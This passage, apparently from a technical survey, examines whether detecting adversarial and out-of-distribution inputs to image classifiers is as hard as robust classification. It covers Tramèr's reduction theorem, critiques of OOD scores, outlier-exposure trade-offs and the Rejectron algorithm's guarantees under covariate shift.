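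The second premise is a theorem. It starts with a system that labels the unaltered image x correctly and, for every perturbation of x within a budget ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. The following classifier never rejects, and withstands perturbations of up to ε/2:

1. Run the system on the perturbed image x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that it does label, and return that label.
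3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search can always succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system labels x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system must label that image correctly.

The conversion also works in reverse, turning a classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε/2 into a detector that withstands ε. The detector rejects any input if the classifier assigns a different label to another input within ε/2 of it. This rule also rejects some unaltered images, so the detector's accuracy on those is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack. If computation is ignored, the option to reject can therefore at most double the perturbation budget that a model withstands.

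The theorem's conversion requires an exact search of all images within ε/2 of the input, which is infeasible for a deep network. The theorem therefore does not supply a practical classifier or rule out a computationally efficient robust detector. Tramèr replies that the conversion needs no extra training data, and that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computation does. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but this accuracy is hard to carry over to new images.

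The theorem can also be used to check published claims. Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that wrongly flagged at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of those attacked with an L2 budget of 4. Its classifier had an error of 5%. These error rates add up to 44%, so the system is right at least 56% of the time, which implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Of 14 detection defences, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, mainly because few of their developers had tried adaptive attacks. Certified results fit the factor of two closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a system with a reject option had 37% at 8/255.

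These results apply only partly to OOD detection. Tramèr's definition of robustness averages over in-distribution images and their perturbed versions, with no OOD inputs, and it counts rejecting a perturbed image as a success. A robust classifier that never rejects anything meets this definition, even though it would accept every OOD input. Conversely, ProoD has proven limits on its confidence around OOD inputs, though its classifier isn't robust. The theorem therefore doesn't show that withstanding outlier attacks is as hard as robust classification.

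Tramèr's check applies to systems claimed to detect attacks on the class label. For the unified methods that Karunanayake and colleagues survey, it tests the claim about adversarial examples but not the claim about OOD inputs.

Detecting OOD inputs under both inlier and outlier attacks is already a robust classification task, with "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as the two classes, so the theorem isn't needed to show the connection. If the OOD inputs come from a fixed distribution, the theorem also implies that allowing the detector to answer "unsure" could at most double the perturbation budget it withstands.

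Robust classification is harder for some pairs of classes than for others. GOOD's guarantee is strong for telling photographs from house numbers, but weak for telling handwritten digits from letters or telling apart photographs of similar objects. The difficulty of labelling attacked CIFAR-10 images is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a house-number reader to reject attacked photographs.

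### Whether a classifier's score measures unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the scores themselves are flawed, even when there is no attacker. Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its own classes. An OOD input may have the same features as a familiar one, in which case no score computed from those features can tell them apart. A high class probability means that one known class fits better than the others, which can be true of an input that belongs to none of them.

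In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from ImageNet classifiers to separate ImageNet images from OOD images, using labelled examples of both. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the error was above 5% for a set of new classes close to ImageNet's. They call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better. Still, every practical detector they compared did worse than this linear classifier,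 which had been trained on the OOD data.

Part of the gap comes from not knowing which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the most useful feature directions, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Detectors that rely on classifier confidence can also fail, because familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and classifiers are less certain about them. These photographs are in-distribution, but the AUROC for separating them from new classes was only about 60%. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, maximum-softmax detection accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a 95% TPR.

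Estimating how common an input is among the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that in-distribution values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores values by their true in-distribution density has an AUROC of 85.5%. A density model centred far to the left fits the data badly, but it has an AUROC of 92.1% because it assigns higher density to smaller values. The ideal score depends on the ratio of the two densities, so it depends on what the OOD inputs are like.

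OE supplies that missing information, but Li and colleagues found that it can harm the classifier. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without outliers from the TIN-597 dataset, three times each. OE improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on MNIST digits. They also tested classification on photographs of the same kinds of object from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption. Accuracy on these shifted images was over 10% lower with OE, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly.

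Li and colleagues attribute this to teaching the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. Lower confidence can't be the whole cause, because accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first. The network must also have become worse at ranking the classes. For a system that will be used in fog, with new cameras or in unfamiliar hospitals, the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in detection.

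Training with outliers doesn't always lower accuracy on ordinary images, however. Hendrycks and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy with OE when they trained with outliers from the start, and Augustin and colleagues also found a slight increase. Those results don't cover shifted images, and the experiment by Li and colleagues used one architecture and one outlier set. A builder should measure accuracy on shifted images of known classes before and after adding outliers.

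Detectors trained on outliers can also be defended against the main objection, because the score from an extra class measures whether an input is OOD, as long as OOD inputs resemble the training outliers. Li and colleagues agree that an extra class is the most natural remedy, but doubt that the training outliers will usually be representative.

To illustrate this, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Using only two kinds of outlier is an extreme test, and a broad web collection would cover much more. For a detector trained on outliers, the objection is therefore mostly the coverage problem again, and a more representative collection would weaken it.

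### What the learner can guarantee if it sees the test inputs

Rejection can come with a guarantee against arbitrary test inputs if the learner may look at them first. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, put no limit on how far an attacker can change an input. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each input has a correct label, which is the same in training and testing.
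2. The correct labelling belongs to a known family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension d.
3. The learner receives the test inputs, without labels, before it decides which to reject.

The attacker chooses the test inputs knowing the training data and the trained classifier. If the detector is fixed, an attacker who finds one misclassified input that it accepts can submit that input repeatedly, until almost every test input is misclassified. The learner therefore needs to see the whole batch, so that it can detect the suspicious cluster of repeated inputs.

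Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search the family for another classifier c that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat until no such c remains.

For example, suppose the correct label is positive inside one unknown interval and negative elsewhere. All 1,000 training numbers, spread between 0 and 10, are negative, so h labels everything negative. The attacker submits 200 copies of 4.372, which falls between the training numbers 4.37 and 4.38. A classifier that is positive only from 4.371 to 4.373 gives the same labels as h on all the training data but different labels on all 200 copies. Rejectron therefore rejects inputs in that small interval, which contains few ordinary inputs.

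When the test inputs come from some distribution Q, the guarantee limits the share of inputs from the training distribution P that the learner rejects plus the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and mislabels. With n training and n test inputs, this sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, achieves an error of about d/n. With d = 10, a limit of 1% takes about 100,000 training inputs and as many test inputs, compared with about 1,000 training inputs in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable in general.

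The price is that the learner may reject a large share of the test inputs:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. If 70% of the test inputs come from P and the rest from a different distribution, the distance is at most 30%. A learner that rejects 1% of inputs from P then rejects at most 31% of the test inputs. If P and Q don't overlap at all, the distance is 100% and the learner may reject every test input.

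An OOD detector is meant to reject everything unfamiliar. Rejectron's guarantee doesn't ensure this because it covers wrong labels, not whether an input belongs to the training distribution. A picture of a mailbox has no correct label in a traffic-sign system, which breaks the guarantee's first premise. Rejectron might accept the picture if every classifier that fits the training data assigns it the same sign label.

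A second version, URejectron, is closer to OOD detection. It ignores the labels and looks for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, then rejects the inputs on which they disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case EMNIST letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. In that test, and in another where an attacker repeated misclassified letters, URejectron kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals or attacked letters. They present these experiments only as a proof of concept.

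Because the method needs a batch of inputs, it suits a content filter that reviews a day's images together but not a car that has to decide about a single sign immediately. If the best classifier in the family has an error of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections total less than the order of √η. For η = 1%, that is about 10%, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where the training data underrepresent some people, because the system could reject those people's inputs more often.

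Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting classifier in the family, which can be hard in practice. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that remain efficient in high dimensions, for families such as halfspaces, where a flat boundary separates the classes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that recent efficient algorithms of this kind make assumptions about the training distribution but not the test distribution. One of them, from *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), fits a polynomial to the training labels, then selects the inputs on which the polynomial's low training error should carry over.

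*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) removes the assumptions about the training distribution for halfspaces, but it lets the learner ask for the labels of points it chooses before it sees the test inputs. A halfspace is far simpler than a deep image classifier, so these guarantees don't yet apply to the detectors that people attack in practice.
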